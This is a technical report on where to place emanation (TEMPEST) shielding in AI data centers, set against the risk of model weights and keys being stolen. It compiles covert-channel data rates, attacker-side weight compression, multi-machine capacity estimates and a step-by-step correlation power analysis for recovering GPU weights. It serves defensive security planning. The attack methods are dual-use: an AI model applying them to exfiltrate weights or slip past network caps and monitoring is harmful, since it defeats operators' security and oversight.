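# Shielding the Key-Management Rooms Instead of the Whole GPU Hall: Where to Put Emanation Protection in an AI Data Center

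## What the design protects and the terms it relies on

Computers give off unintended signals through weak radio waves, small fluctuations on the power line, sound, and blinking status lights. Signals that reveal the data inside the machine are called compromising emanations. TEMPEST, originally a classified US code name, is the US and NATO term for the study of these emanations and for the standards that limit them. Governments have long applied such standards to cipher rooms and embassies. AI data centers raise the same problem on a larger scale, since one site can hold tens of thousands of processors. A site's most valuable secret is the set of learned numbers, called weights, that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's restrictions.

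One way to protect such a site is to give full TEMPEST-grade protection only to a small group of rooms, the key-management enclave, and lighter measures to the accelerator hall, the large room of GPUs or similar chips where models train and run. The enclave contains the hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that create, store and use cryptographic keys without releasing them unencrypted. It also contains the checkpoint vault, which stores saved copies of the weights, and is where key ceremonies take place. These are scripted and witnessed procedures in which several people create, back up or activate a top-level key. The argument for this division is that a key is a few hundred bits long and the weights run to trillions of bits, so a faint physical leak that could expose a key would take far too long to expose a model.

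The split has no named author, and no published standard for AI data centers appears to adopt it. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, notes that the field lacks established standards and leaves buildings and physical infrastructure to a separate effort. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis, finds that current standards rarely recommend sufficient emanation controls outside classified settings. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) instead requires TEMPEST countermeasures in every area that may process or store protected information, including the hall. More documents are on the way, and the agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists talks on three separate standards or frameworks for AI data centers. For now the split is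 a design option that has to be justified by its physics and its costs.

### How equipment leaks

A digital circuit stores ones and zeros as voltages. To change a bit, a transistor charges or discharges a wire with a short pulse of current. The changing current produces changing electric and magnetic fields, and circuit traces and cables act as accidental antennas that radiate part of the energy as radio waves. Only bits that change cause these pulses, so the pattern of pulses depends on the data. According to IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security*, every switching transistor and every transfer on a data bus radiates. The review *Mitigating Compromising Electromagnetic Emanations in Tempest-Compliant Equipment Design* (2026) names dense interconnections, switching power converters and high-speed input and output as typical sources. An accelerator hall has many of each.

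People can notice the effect without special equipment. In *Side Channels*, a chapter of a standard security textbook, Anderson (2020) recalls a school computer from 1972 with a 1.5 MHz clock. A radio tuned to that frequency whistled in the machine room, and the whistle changed with the data. Some people used the sound for debugging, and one pupil wrote subroutines that played tunes.

Signals leave a building by several routes. NSA's *TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the US signals intelligence agency, reports that radiated signals can sometimes reach half a mile or more. Conducted signals can travel a mile or more because the equipment induces them on nearby power lines, telephone lines or even water pipes. A power cable can also pick up a radio signal inside the building and carry it next door. Sound is harder to exploit. The agency's engineers found that a microphone generally had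 to be in the same room as the machine, and that a sheet of paper in between could spoil the recording, although a directional microphone with a clear line to the equipment worked from hundreds of feet away. They also found that ordinary acoustic tile helped eavesdroppers by removing echoes. Light is another route wherever a window or open door gives a view of displays and indicator lamps.

Those distances come from electromechanical cipher machines, which produced large, slow, regular pulses. They show which routes exist, but not how far away anyone could read a modern GPU's emanations, because a GPU switches far smaller charges billions of times a second beside thousands of others doing the same.

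### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel is a physical signal that equipment leaks during normal work and that an outsider measures and analyses. In a covert channel, malicious code or hardware inside the facility deliberately varies a signal to send data out, for instance by switching a processor between heavy and light load. The size argument applies quite differently to the two.

For a covert channel the arithmetic is simple:

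> leak time = size of the secret in bits ÷ rate of the channel in bits per second

The code inside controls what is sent and in what order, and an engineer can measure how fast the channel runs. A terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, about 31 billion times as many as a 256-bit key, so it takes about 31 billion times as long to send at the same rate. Their size may therefore protect the weights if the channel is slow enough, but the key is too small to be protected this way.

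In a side channel, nobody inside arranges the data for the listener. An eavesdropper outside receives a mixed signal from everything the equipment is doing at once, and can learn the secret only if some part of that signal depends on it in a way that analysis can separate. Repetition helps the attacker because averaging 10,000 recordings of the same operation cuts random noise a hundredfold. A device that uses one key again and again therefore gradually reveals it. Weights repeat too, since a model in service reads the same numbers for every piece of text it produces. Their protection comes from the large number of separate values an attacker would have to recover and the difficulty of telling one from another. Neither of these is a rate in bits per second, so a speed measured in a covert-channel experiment does not give the speed of a side channel.

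The size argument has a respectable history in network security. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, suggested using hardware to limit a weight-storage system's total output to perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. The experts it interviewed disagreed sharply over whether such limits work and what they cost. Thiergart and colleagues adopt the same idea and say it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. In both proposals, the operator sets the limit by choosing a slow cable or a device that counts bits. The split applies the same conclusion to emanations, but the operator does not set their rate, so someone has to measure how much those channels can carry.

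### Red, black and decibels

TEMPEST practice labels equipment and wiring red if they carry unencrypted secrets and black if they carry only encrypted or harmless data. NIST's *RED/BLACK concept* reproduces the official US definition, which is the separation of circuits that handle classified plain text from circuits that handle unclassified information. Without enough separation, a red signal can couple onto a black cable and leave the building on it. Any device with both red and black connections needs particular care, including an HSM, which holds unencrypted keys inside and has a network port on the outside. Separation is also expensive to maintain. Anderson gives the example of an air base operations room with hundreds of cables leading out of it, where filtering them all and policing every later change can cost millions.

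By this definition the accelerator hall is red, because chips have to compute on unencrypted weights even if the weights arrive encrypted. The split therefore gives some red equipment less than full protection by design, and it depends heavily on the size argument to justify this.

The SL5 draft's term "Weight Enclave" can be confusing. It means the isolated part of the network whose machines have direct access to the most sensitive models. This part includes much of the accelerator hall, which the key-management enclave leaves out.

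Engineers state the strength of a shield as attenuation, the reduction of a signal, in decibels (dB):

> attenuation in dB = 10 × log₁₀(power before ÷ power after) = 20 × log₁₀(field before ÷ field after)

A 50 dB shield cuts a signal's power by a factor of 100,000 but its field strength by a factor of only about 316, because power is proportional to the square of field strength. Attenuations in series add, so in the ideal case a rack that provides 20 dB inside a room that provides 30 dB gives 50 dB in total.

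Distance also weakens the signal. In open space, well away from the source, field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so 50 dB of shielding has the same effect as moving the antenna 316 times farther away, from 10 metres to about 3 kilometres. After campaigners showed in 2006 that they could eavesdrop on Dutch voting machines from several tens of metres away, the government required the machines to meet "Zone 1 - 12dB". Equipment in zone 1 should be safe from a listener 20 metres away. Reducing emissions by a further 12 dB cuts field strength by a factor of four, so the requirement brought the safe distance down to 5 metres.

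A wall's decibel rating measures only how much the wall weakens signals passing through it. An unfiltered power cable can still carry a signal past the best shielding.

### The keys that stand in for the weights

Encryption turns the problem of guarding a very large secret into the problem of guarding a very small one. Once an operator has encrypted a terabyte of weights under a 256-bit key, the encrypted copy can sit on ordinary disks and travel over ordinary cables, and the key is what needs guarding. Large systems don't stop at one key. They use a chain, in which each arrow below means "encrypts":

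> root key (stays inside the HSM) → wrapping key → data key → weights

The data key encrypts the model weights. A wrapping key encrypts many data keys, perhaps one for each model or checkpoint, and the root key encrypts the wrapping keys. An operator can therefore replace a wrapping key by re-encrypting only the short data keys, without touching the weights. This arrangement also concentrates risk, because a thief with one data key can decrypt one set of weights, while a thief with the root key can decrypt all the keys below it and every set of weights they protect. In either case the thief also needs a copy of the encrypted files, but encryption is meant to protect the weights even if those files are stolen, so operators store and ship them with less care.

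To use a model, the operator runs the chain in reverse. The HSM recovers the wrapping key and then the data key, which a machine needs to decrypt the weights. That machine is usually outside the HSM, and often outside the enclave, because HSMs are not built to decrypt terabytes quickly.

Protecting keys first is an old priority. Cipher machines might leak individual messages, but the NSA history calls a leak that lets an enemy reconstruct the daily key "absolutely the worse thing that can happen to us".

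### From the Bell mixer to RAND's five levels

The study of emanations began by accident in 1943, when a researcher at Bell Telephone was testing the 131-B2 mixer, a machine that encrypted teleprinter messages by combining them with a tape of key characters. An oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine stepped, and the researcher could read the message from the spikes. The US Army's Signal Corps, which was using the mixers in the war, wanted proof. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher center, and recorded its signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75 percent of the text.

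Bell proposed three remedies that are still the basic ones: shielding against radiated signals, filtering for cables, and masking, which means hiding the signal among others. Bell built a mixer with shielding and filters, but had to enclose the machine almost completely to contain the signals. The enclosure trapped heat, made maintenance very difficult and kept operators from the controls. The Signal Corps rejected the mixer and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across instead. Proposals to shield a whole accelerator hall will face the same objections.

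People then forgot about the leak until 1951, when the CIA rediscovered it in the same mixer and read plain text a quarter of a mile down the signal line. The policy that followed required stations to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teleprinters at once as masking, or get a waiver. According to the NSA history, the 200 feet was arbitrary. It wasn't based on measurements, but was the largest zone that most stations could be expected to control.

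Anderson writes that NATO governments spent billions of dollars a year on shielding from the 1960s, and realised after the Cold War that usually nobody had been listening. He judges that defenders have consistently underestimated some side channels while spending unreasonable sums against others. Governments moved to a zone system, in which they keep the most sensitive data on the equipment farthest from the perimeter and shield only where they must. The split between enclave and hall follows the same approach.

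Emanation attacks are rare, but their targets look much like a leading AI laboratory. In 1962 an American officer in Japan found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital across the street from his cipher center. It was gone by the next day. According to Anderson, the Snowden papers show that the US used such methods mainly against the few diplomatic missions to the United Nations in New York whose computers it could not get into with malware. A data center that keeps malware out becomes the same kind of target.

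The protection needed depends on the attacker. The usual scale is RAND's, which defines five security levels by the operations a system could withstand. Its lists of measures for each level are based largely on interviews with about thirty experts.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | What RAND lists that bears on emanations |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Nothing specific |
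| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Nothing specific |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Regular sweeps for unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Protection of weight storage against eavesdropping and the simplest TEMPEST attacks; hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection equal to that for Top Secret compartmented information; advanced measures against side channels |

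Emanations are hardly a concern below SL4, so an operator defending against criminals has little reason to build either version of the design. The experts disagreed widely about SL5, the top of the scale, and side-channel attacks were among the subjects they disagreed about most. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from the leading laboratories, is trying to change that by 2028 or 2029. Its standard, which has been at draft 0.1 since March 2026, supplements NIST's general catalogue of security controls and focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force still lists how much attenuation a shielded rack needs as an open problem.

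## Testing the claim that weights are too large to leak

How much shielding the accelerator hall needs depends on how fast malicious code inside it could send data out. A large model would be safe behind ordinary walls if the rate were a few bits per second, but not if it were a few hundred thousand.

A model with one trillion weights, stored in 8 bits each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. Sending it at 1 kbit/s (1,000 bits per second) would take 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 254 years. To finish within a year, the channel would have to carry about 254 kbit/s continuously.

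| Rate of the channel | Time to send a 256-bit key | Time to send one trillion 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s | 4 minutes | 254,000 years |
| 100 bit/s | 3 seconds | 2,540 years |
| 1 kbit/s | 0.3 seconds | 254 years |
| 21 kbit/s | 0.01 seconds | 12 years |
| 254 kbit/s | 0.001 seconds | 1 year |
| 1 Mbit/s | 0.0003 seconds | 93 days |

These times apply only to covert channels. Passive measurement of GPUs doing normal work needs a different test.

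### What published channels have achieved

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on air-gapped computers, which have no network connection to the outside. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) compared these experiments by medium, and *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) lists data rates for several more. The highest optical rate comes from *LED-it-GO* (2017), while *POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020) measured how an acoustic channel slows with distance. Radio is the fastest medium. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tabulated earlier radio channels and tested its own in an unshielded office and outdoors. None of these experiments used a rack of AI accelerators. The closest is *Bit2Watt* (2026), which sent 50 bits without an error from a test bench with six GPUs.

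| Medium | Published rate | Distance | Test conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 100–300 kbit/s | Under 3 m | Software-defined radio as receiver | Sun and colleagues |
| Radio | 21.6 kbit/s, then 21.0 kbit/s | 10 m, then 40 m | Unshielded office, commodity receiver | Sun and colleagues |
| Radio | About 1.2 kbit/s (nominal) | 87.5 m | Outdoors, commodity receiver | Sun and colleagues |
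| Radio, close range | 100 bit/s | Antenna beside the equipment | Six-GPU test bench | *Bit2Watt* |
| Optical | Up to 4,000 bit/s | Line of sight | Light sensor as receiver | *LED-it-GO* |
| Optical | Up to 120 bit/s | Line of sight | Phone camera as receiver | Park and colleagues |
| Acoustic | Up to 40 bit/s, then 5 bit/s | Within 1 m, then 6 m | Desktop computers | *POWER-SUPPLaY* |
| Power line | 10 or 1,000 bit/s | Along the wiring | Current sensor on the line | Choi and colleagues |
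| Thermal | Up to 8 bits an hour | 40 cm | Two adjacent computers | Park and colleagues |

Every channel in the table is fast enough to leak a key, including the thermal one, which would send 256 bits in 32 hours. Leaking the weights within a year requires 254 kbit/s, and only the fastest radio channel reaches that rate. At its top speed of 300 kbit/s, it would need about 309 days. But it worked only within 3 metres, so the attacker's receiver would have to be inside the hall or right against its wall. The radio channel that reached 40 metres would need 12 years. On these figures, the size argument holds for one computer sending a full 8-bit model to a receiver outside the building.

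The figures are rough. Park and colleagues report that an early experiment with radio signals from computer memory achieved 1 to 2 bit/s at no more than 1.5 metres, while Sun and colleagues report 100 bit/s to 1 kbit/s at up to 5.5 metres for the same experiment. The rate also depends heavily on the receiver. In an optical test, replacing a phone camera with a light sensor raised it more than thirtyfold.

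The published rates are not upper limits. The fastest radio entry in the comparison in *LED-it-GO*, from 2017, was 4,800 bit/s, and the top rate that Sun and colleagues list eight years later is about 60 times higher. Many of these researchers set out to steal passwords and keys, so they had little reason to go faster. Choi and colleagues, whose channel reaches at most 1 bit/s, explicitly aim it at short secrets. A state that wanted a model would have reason to build something better. On the other hand, the tests were done near one or a few computers, and a hall full of working accelerators is a much noisier place for a receiver. The 21 kbit/s result also came from a display cable, which most servers in a hall do not have. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more, so a designer can't take the hall's leak rate directly from the table.

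### Smaller copies of the same model

The easiest way to speed up a leak is to send fewer bits. Operators already commonly use quantization, which stores each weight with less precision, to serve models at 8 or 4 bits per weight instead of the original 16. An attacker can compress the weights further than an operator, whose copy has to run fast, because the attacker can spend weeks after the theft repairing the damage from compression.

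Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how far an attacker could compress a model's weights before stealing them. Their method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the nearest entry from a short list of typical patterns. It then does the same with the remaining error, up to four times. After the theft, the attacker expands the copy and trains it briefly to repair the damage. The method compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of its original size. The repaired model scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, against 56.5 percent for the original. The repair took one billion tokens (word fragments) of training text, about 0.01 percent of what the original model had learned from. Random weights given the same training scored no better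 than guessing, which shows that the repaired model's knowledge came from the stolen copy.

The result for a model of 7 billion weights was weaker. At about 1.5 bits per weight, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, although the researchers gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. They also suggest that a model of 70 billion weights might shrink to 0.1 bits per weight, but they base this only on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals. Nobody ran the full set of tests on the restored model. Roughly 1 bit per weight is therefore a reasonable planning figure, and 0.1 bits is a pessimistic one.

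| Bits per weight | Size of one trillion weights | Leak time at 21 kbit/s | Rate needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 × 10¹² bits | 12 years | 254 kbit/s |
| 4 | 4 × 10¹² bits | 6 years | 127 kbit/s |
| 1.15 | 1.15 × 10¹² bits | 21 months | 36 kbit/s |
| 0.1 | 10¹¹ bits | 55 days | 3.2 kbit/s |

To compress the model, the attacker's code has to process all of it on the machines it has taken over, and Brown and colleagues note that the defender might notice the extra computing. But compression greatly reduces the protection that the model's size provides. A channel that would need 12 years to leak the 8-bit model would need less than two to leak a compressed copy that may work nearly as well.

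### Partial copies and patient attackers

The arithmetic so far rests on the assumption that an attacker needs all the weights. Brown and colleagues make the same assumption and treat part of a model as worth far less than the whole. This is plausible, since a model's layers work in sequence and a missing one breaks the chain, but their own compression results give some reason to doubt it. Removing more than nine tenths of a model's bits left a kind of partial copy, and a little training made it useful again. Nobody seems to have measured how much a thief could do with, say, 80 percent of a large model. Some pieces, such as adapters and design documents, are also valuable by themselves and far smaller than the full weights.

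A slow leak also has to go unnoticed for a long time. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance of detection each day:

> probability of success = (1 − p)ᵀ

Here p is the daily chance that the defender notices and T is the number of days the leak takes. With p at 0.1 percent, the value they assume, a leak that lasts a year succeeds 69 percent of the time. With p at 1 percent, it succeeds less than 3 percent of the time. Leaking slowly works well only against a defender who isn't looking for the signal, and a defender who monitors only the network has almost no chance of noticing a radio signal. Regular radio surveys of the site could therefore do as much against a slow leak as a large reduction in its rate.

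The model may also lose its value before the leak finishes. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* about leaks that last months or years, which they distinguish from theft over days or weeks and from fast theft that ends before anyone can react. If a model stays valuable for only six months, the attacker needs twice the rate in the table above. This argument works best for commercial secrets. A model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after its owner has released a better one, so the designer should measure its useful life to an attacker in years.

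An operator can also change the weights while a leak is under way. Certain rotations of a model's internal matrices change the numbers but not the model's output, so fragments leaked before and after a rotation would not fit together. When Brown and colleagues tried to defeat this countermeasure, they realigned a single layer in only tens of training steps but found it much harder to recover an entire small model. Regular rotation would probably slow a patient attacker, but it is not strong enough protection for a hall's design to rely on.

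### When many machines send at once

A hall contains thousands of servers, and an attacker who controls one may control many. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. If each had its own 1 kbit/s channel, the time needed to leak the 8-bit model would fall from 254 years to about nine days. This is realistic on a network because every server has its own cable. Through the air or along a power line, it depends on whether the signals interfere with each other.

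Shannon's capacity formula gives the highest rate at which any method of encoding can send data reliably over a noisy channel:

> C = B × log₂(1 + S ÷ N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, S is the signal power that arrives at the receiver, and N is the noise power in the same band. When several machines send independently to one receiver in one band, *Resource Allocation in Multiple Access Channels* (2008) gives the corresponding limit on their total rate:

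> total rate ≤ B × log₂(1 + (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₘ) ÷ N)

Together, the machines can send data no faster than one machine transmitting with their combined power, as *Joint Node Selection and Resource Allocation Optimization for Cooperative Sensing* (2024) states in a proof of the same theorem. The logarithm in the formula keeps the gain from extra senders small only if each one's signal is already strong. The table below applies the formula to a band 100 kHz wide.

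| Signal from one machine, relative to the noise | Limit for one machine | Limit for 10,000 machines in the same band | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the noise | 100 kbit/s | 1.3 Mbit/s | 13 times |
| One hundredth of the noise | 1.4 kbit/s | 670 kbit/s | 460 times |
| One ten-thousandth of the noise | 14 bit/s | 100 kbit/s | 6,900 times |

Distance and moderate shielding push each machine's signal far below the noise, and under those conditions 10,000 machines provide almost 7,000 times the capacity of one. A designer who declares the hall safe because a single server, tested from the car park, could leak no more than 14 bit/s may be underestimating the hall's capacity by a factor of several thousand.

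The limit assumes that the machines send independently. If they all send the same signal in step, their fields add up instead of their powers, and 10,000 machines can deliver up to 100 million times the power of one. That would raise the weakest case in the table from 100 kbit/s to 1.3 Mbit/s. Near 1 GHz, the signals would have to line up at the receiver to within a fraction of a nanosecond, which is very hard to achieve across a large hall. On a power line, where a signal may change only a few thousand times a second, lining them up to within tens of microseconds would be enough.

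Real receivers fall short of Shannon's limit. Sun and colleagues note that when several computers transmit at once on the same settings, the receiver may be unable to tell them apart. If the computers take turns instead, they share one channel's rate, so the total rate does not increase.

Total capacity grows with the number of machines when their signals travel separately. Machines can use different frequency bands, or the attacker can place receivers so that each picks up a different group of machines. Light signals are the easiest to separate because a camera can record thousands of indicator lamps as distinct points. At the published phone-camera rate of 120 bit/s per lamp, 10,000 visible lamps would carry 1.2 Mbit/s and could send the 8-bit model in 77 days. This extreme case assumes a clear view of every lamp, which a windowless wall would block. Heat is no threat to the weights even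 at this scale, because 10,000 separate thermal channels would carry about 22 bit/s in total and each machine would need a receiver within 40 centimetres.

Server power feeds fall in between. Machines on one feed share a conductor, but separate feeds can act as separate channels for an attacker who can tap each one. Their signals mix again where the feeds join.

At the 100 bit/s that *Bit2Watt* achieved, an attacker would need about 2,540 independent channels to send the 8-bit model in a year, or 365 to send a copy at 1.15 bits per weight. A large hall has many more machines than that. The main obstacle for the attacker is that the channels share a medium. Distance is another, since the experiment had its antenna right beside the equipment.

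### Why a network cap does not help here

Control SC-7(10) of the SL5 Standard requires operators to limit, in hardware, how much data can flow out of a Weight Enclave over the network. Thiergart and colleagues give no figure, but tell operators to base the limit on the model's size and their own assessment of the threat, so that theft would take unacceptably long even if undetected. Larger transfers must be made on encrypted physical media.

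The cap depends on the models being much larger than the outputs, and the standard calls for other controls where they are not. For a popular public service, the models probably aren't much larger. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive about 240,000 bits of text, which comes to 2.4 × 10¹³ bits a day. Their example model has 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, or 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, only slightly more than one day's output. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* estimates that the lifetime output of a laboratory's most powerful model may exceed its size, though probably by no more than a few orders of magnitude. The assumption is more plausible for the SL5 network, which has no outside connections and serves internal research. Even there, Thiergart and colleagues recommend trimming the outputs before they cross the network boundary, for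 example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning.

A cap on the data leaving a data center can limit theft even if nobody catches the thief. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, whatever the method of attack. It adds that text compresses far better than weights do, so operators could compress their outputs and set tighter limits. But this is true for every method of attack only if the 10 GB includes everything that leaves by radio, power line, sound and light, which a device that counts bits on a network cable doesn't measure.

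RAND suggests limiting outgoing network traffic to 5 percent of the model's size per year, which averages about 12.7 kbit/s for one trillion 8-bit weights. Sun and colleagues measured a radio channel that carried 21 kbit/s at 40 metres. If an attacker managed the same from a server hall, that channel alone would carry more than the whole network allowance, and the bit counter would not register it.

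Hidden network channels aren't necessarily much faster, either. Brown and colleagues consider an attacker with 200,000 fake accounts who hides data in a tenth of the text those accounts receive. The attacker would extract about 56 kbit/s, less than three times the rate of the radio channel. To slow such theft further, Rinberg and colleagues check a model's answers by recomputing them. They estimate that this would extend the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days, but they explicitly assume that there are no side channels. As such network controls improve, attackers have more reason to try a physical route.

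The SL5 Standard covers emanations through separate TEMPEST requirements, including shielded racks for machines that process the protected models, rather than through its cap. Shielding the enclave instead of the whole hall drops part of that protection on the grounds that the weights are too large to leak, so the designer has to set a limit on leakage through the physical channels and show that the hall stays below it.

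### The leak rate to rule out

The limit follows from the leak-time formula turned around:

> highest tolerable rate = number of weights × bits per weight after compression ÷ time the model must stay secret

An attacker who sends a one-trillion-weight model at 8 bits per weight over one year needs 254 kbit/s. That rate makes the split look safe, but a designer should not use it because it assumes the attacker doesn't compress the weights. At 1.15 bits per weight, the rate falls to 36 kbit/s. Dividing by ten to allow for longer secrecy, useful partial copies and better compression gives about 3.6 kbit/s. The untested figure of 0.1 bits per weight gives nearly the same rate, 3.2 kbit/s, without that margin.

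A sensible leakage target for a model of this size is therefore about 3 kbit/s for the whole hall, across all machines and media. The target falls in proportion for a smaller model or a longer period of secrecy. One channel like the office radio link would exceed it sevenfold. Divided among 10,000 servers, the target allows each about a third of a bit per second, which is slower than nearly every published channel except heat. No operator could enforce such a limit server by server, so protection has to come from weakening or blocking the combined signal on its way out.

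Shannon's formula converts the target capacity into a signal-to-noise ratio. In a radio band 100 MHz wide, a capacity of 3.2 kbit/s corresponds to a total signal about 47 dB below the noise, or roughly one part in 45,000. The signal has to stay that weak at the nearest place where someone could put a receiver, even with every machine in the hall sending. An ordinary spectrum display would show nothing at that level, so a survey that finds no signal outside the building does not prove that the hall meets the target. The engineer has to measure up close a machine deliberately made to emit strongly, add the contribution of the others, and subtract the calculated losses from the walls and distance.

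A hall that meets the target still does not protect a key. At 3 kbit/s, a 256-bit key leaks in less than a tenth of a second. For the whole key to take more than a year to leak, the hall would have to leak less than one bit every 34 hours.

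## What accelerators radiate in normal operation

Accelerators radiate even when no malicious code is running in the hall. They multiply the model's weights by users' data trillions of times a second, and the resulting radio signals and power fluctuations depend slightly on the numbers being multiplied. Researchers have used these signals to recover individual weights, first with a probe resting on the chip and in 2026, less completely, with an antenna a metre away. Nobody has copied a large model this way. A model's architecture and the kind of work it is doing are much easier to recover.

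### Recovering one weight

The usual method is correlation power analysis, which grew out of attacks on smart cards in the 1990s. The attacker guesses a weight's value, calculates how much power the chip would use if the guess were right, and compares that prediction with the measurement.

This works because a neural network mostly computes weighted sums. The chip multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total:

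> new total = old total + weight × input

The total sits in a register, a tiny store inside the processor. When the new total overwrites the old one, some of the register's bits flip, and each flip uses a little energy. The attack has five steps:

1. Run the network on many different known inputs and record the signal each time. Each recording is a trace.
2. List every value the unknown weight could have. An 8-bit weight has 256.
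3. For each possible value and each input, calculate how many bits in the register would flip.
4. Find the moment in the traces when the overwrite happens, and calculate how well each value's predictions correlate with the signal at that moment.
5. Keep the value with the highest correlation, use it to calculate the new total, and move on to the next weight.

Suppose the old total is 0 and the weight is either 3 or 5. An input of 2 gives a total of 6 or 10, which is 110 or 1010 in binary. Either total flips two bits, so this input doesn't distinguish the weights. An input of 3 gives 9 or 15, which is 1001 or 1111, so a weight of 3 flips two bits and a weight of 5 flips four. The difference is tiny beside the noise from the rest of the chip, but it adds up over many traces. When noise dominates, the number of traces needed is inversely proportional to the signal's power, so a signal with a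 tenth of the power takes ten times as many.

*SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), found that attacks on weights generally require the attacker to know the exact inputs and the model's architecture in advance, and to have an identical device to practise on. A customer of a public AI service knows their own inputs, but not those of other customers whose requests the chip processes at the same time.

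### From a probe on the chip to an antenna a metre away

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to recover weights from a GPU through its emissions (*BarraCUDA*, 2023). They placed a probe directly over the chip on two small Nvidia boards for cameras and robots, the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports that the attack on the Jetson Nano, the older board, took about 15 million traces over 10 days.

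In *Kraken*, an overlapping team (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2026) extended the attack to the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication in large models. *BarraCUDA* had targeted the GPU's general-purpose cores and predicted the power use of one thread, or stream of instructions, at a time. But a GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and here one instruction multiplied the same weight by 16 different inputs at once, so the team added up the predicted flips for all 16. They also combined measurements from two or three moments in a trace, because an image network reuses each weight as it scans across the picture.

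Their test network had only two layers, and they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer. The paper gives the average number of traces this took as 300,000 in one place and 100,000 in another. In the best case shown, which combined three moments, about 10,000 traces were enough.

| Experiment | Chip and weights | Position of sensor | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano, 16-bit | On the chip | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters from two layers |
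| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit | On the chip | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | 316 parameters from one layer |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit | On the chip | 100,000 or 300,000 on average, 10,000 at best | All 288 weights of one layer |
| *Kraken* | RTX 4090, 16-bit | 100 cm away, through glass | 2 million | Correct values of three weights ranked 0, 4 and 11 |

*Kraken* compares its average trace counts with the millions of traces that *BarraCUDA* needed, but *BarraCUDA* also reports an average of 300,000 traces for 8-bit weights on the same board. *Kraken* is still an improvement, since its attack worked against a faster clock and busier circuits, but a smaller one than the comparison suggests.

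The last experiment in the table matters most for a building. It used an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. The card's core clock radiates at 2,565 MHz, and the chip's activity slightly changes the strength of that signal, much as speech changes the strength of an AM radio broadcast. The team picked up the signal with an antenna and a software-defined radio, a receiver that does most of its signal processing in software. They ran each of 4,000 inputs 500 times, recording 2 million traces in total, and averaged the repeats.

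They then tried to recover one weight in each of three matrices in the model's first layer. Each weight had 5,106 possible values. The attack ranked the correct value first in the first matrix, fifth in the second and twelfth in the third, so it identified one weight and narrowed the other two to a short list of candidates. A random ordering would do this well on all three less than once in a billion tries. This assumes the team didn't select these three results from a larger set. The paper presents them as examples and doesn't give an overall success rate.

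The team also made the task easier by assuming that the attacker already knew the seven weights that come before the target in the same sum. They describe the result as a proof of concept and say that the far-field leak, which an antenna picks up at a distance, isn't yet practical to exploit. Distance and glass weakened the leak, since 1 million traces at 25 cm without glass gave better results than 2 million at 100 cm through glass. They think metal shielding would solve the far-field problem without software changes, although they did not test a shield. They consider shielding much less useful against someone who can put a probe on the chip.

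### What stands in the way of a full copy

Each trace records a whole run of the network and contains a little information about every weight the chip used. *BarraCUDA* collected one set of traces and analysed it again for each weight. Horváth and colleagues point out in their survey that a larger model makes each trace longer. It doesn't require a new set of traces for every weight, so multiplying 100,000 traces by a trillion weights doesn't show that theft is impossible.

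The analysis, however, must be repeated for each weight. *BarraCUDA* took about five minutes of computing on a gaming GPU for each 8-bit weight. At that speed, a trillion weights would take about 9.5 million years on one GPU, or 95 years on 100,000 of them. Better software and fewer traces would shorten this, and the work is easy to divide among machines. Horvath and colleagues judged that they lacked the resources to extract their full image model, which has millions of weights, but that a well-funded company or state would have them. A trillion-weight model is at least a hundred thousand times larger.

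Tensor Cores are harder to attack because they add several products together before writing the total to a register. On the RTX 4090, each total combines eight products, so an attacker would have to guess eight 16-bit weights at once, or 2¹²⁸ combinations, to predict the bit flips. *Kraken* avoided this in its near-field experiment by setting three of every four inputs to zero so that only one weight affected the total. This doesn't work on a language model, which converts each token into a fixed list of numbers. An attacker can choose the tokens but can't set individual numbers to zero.

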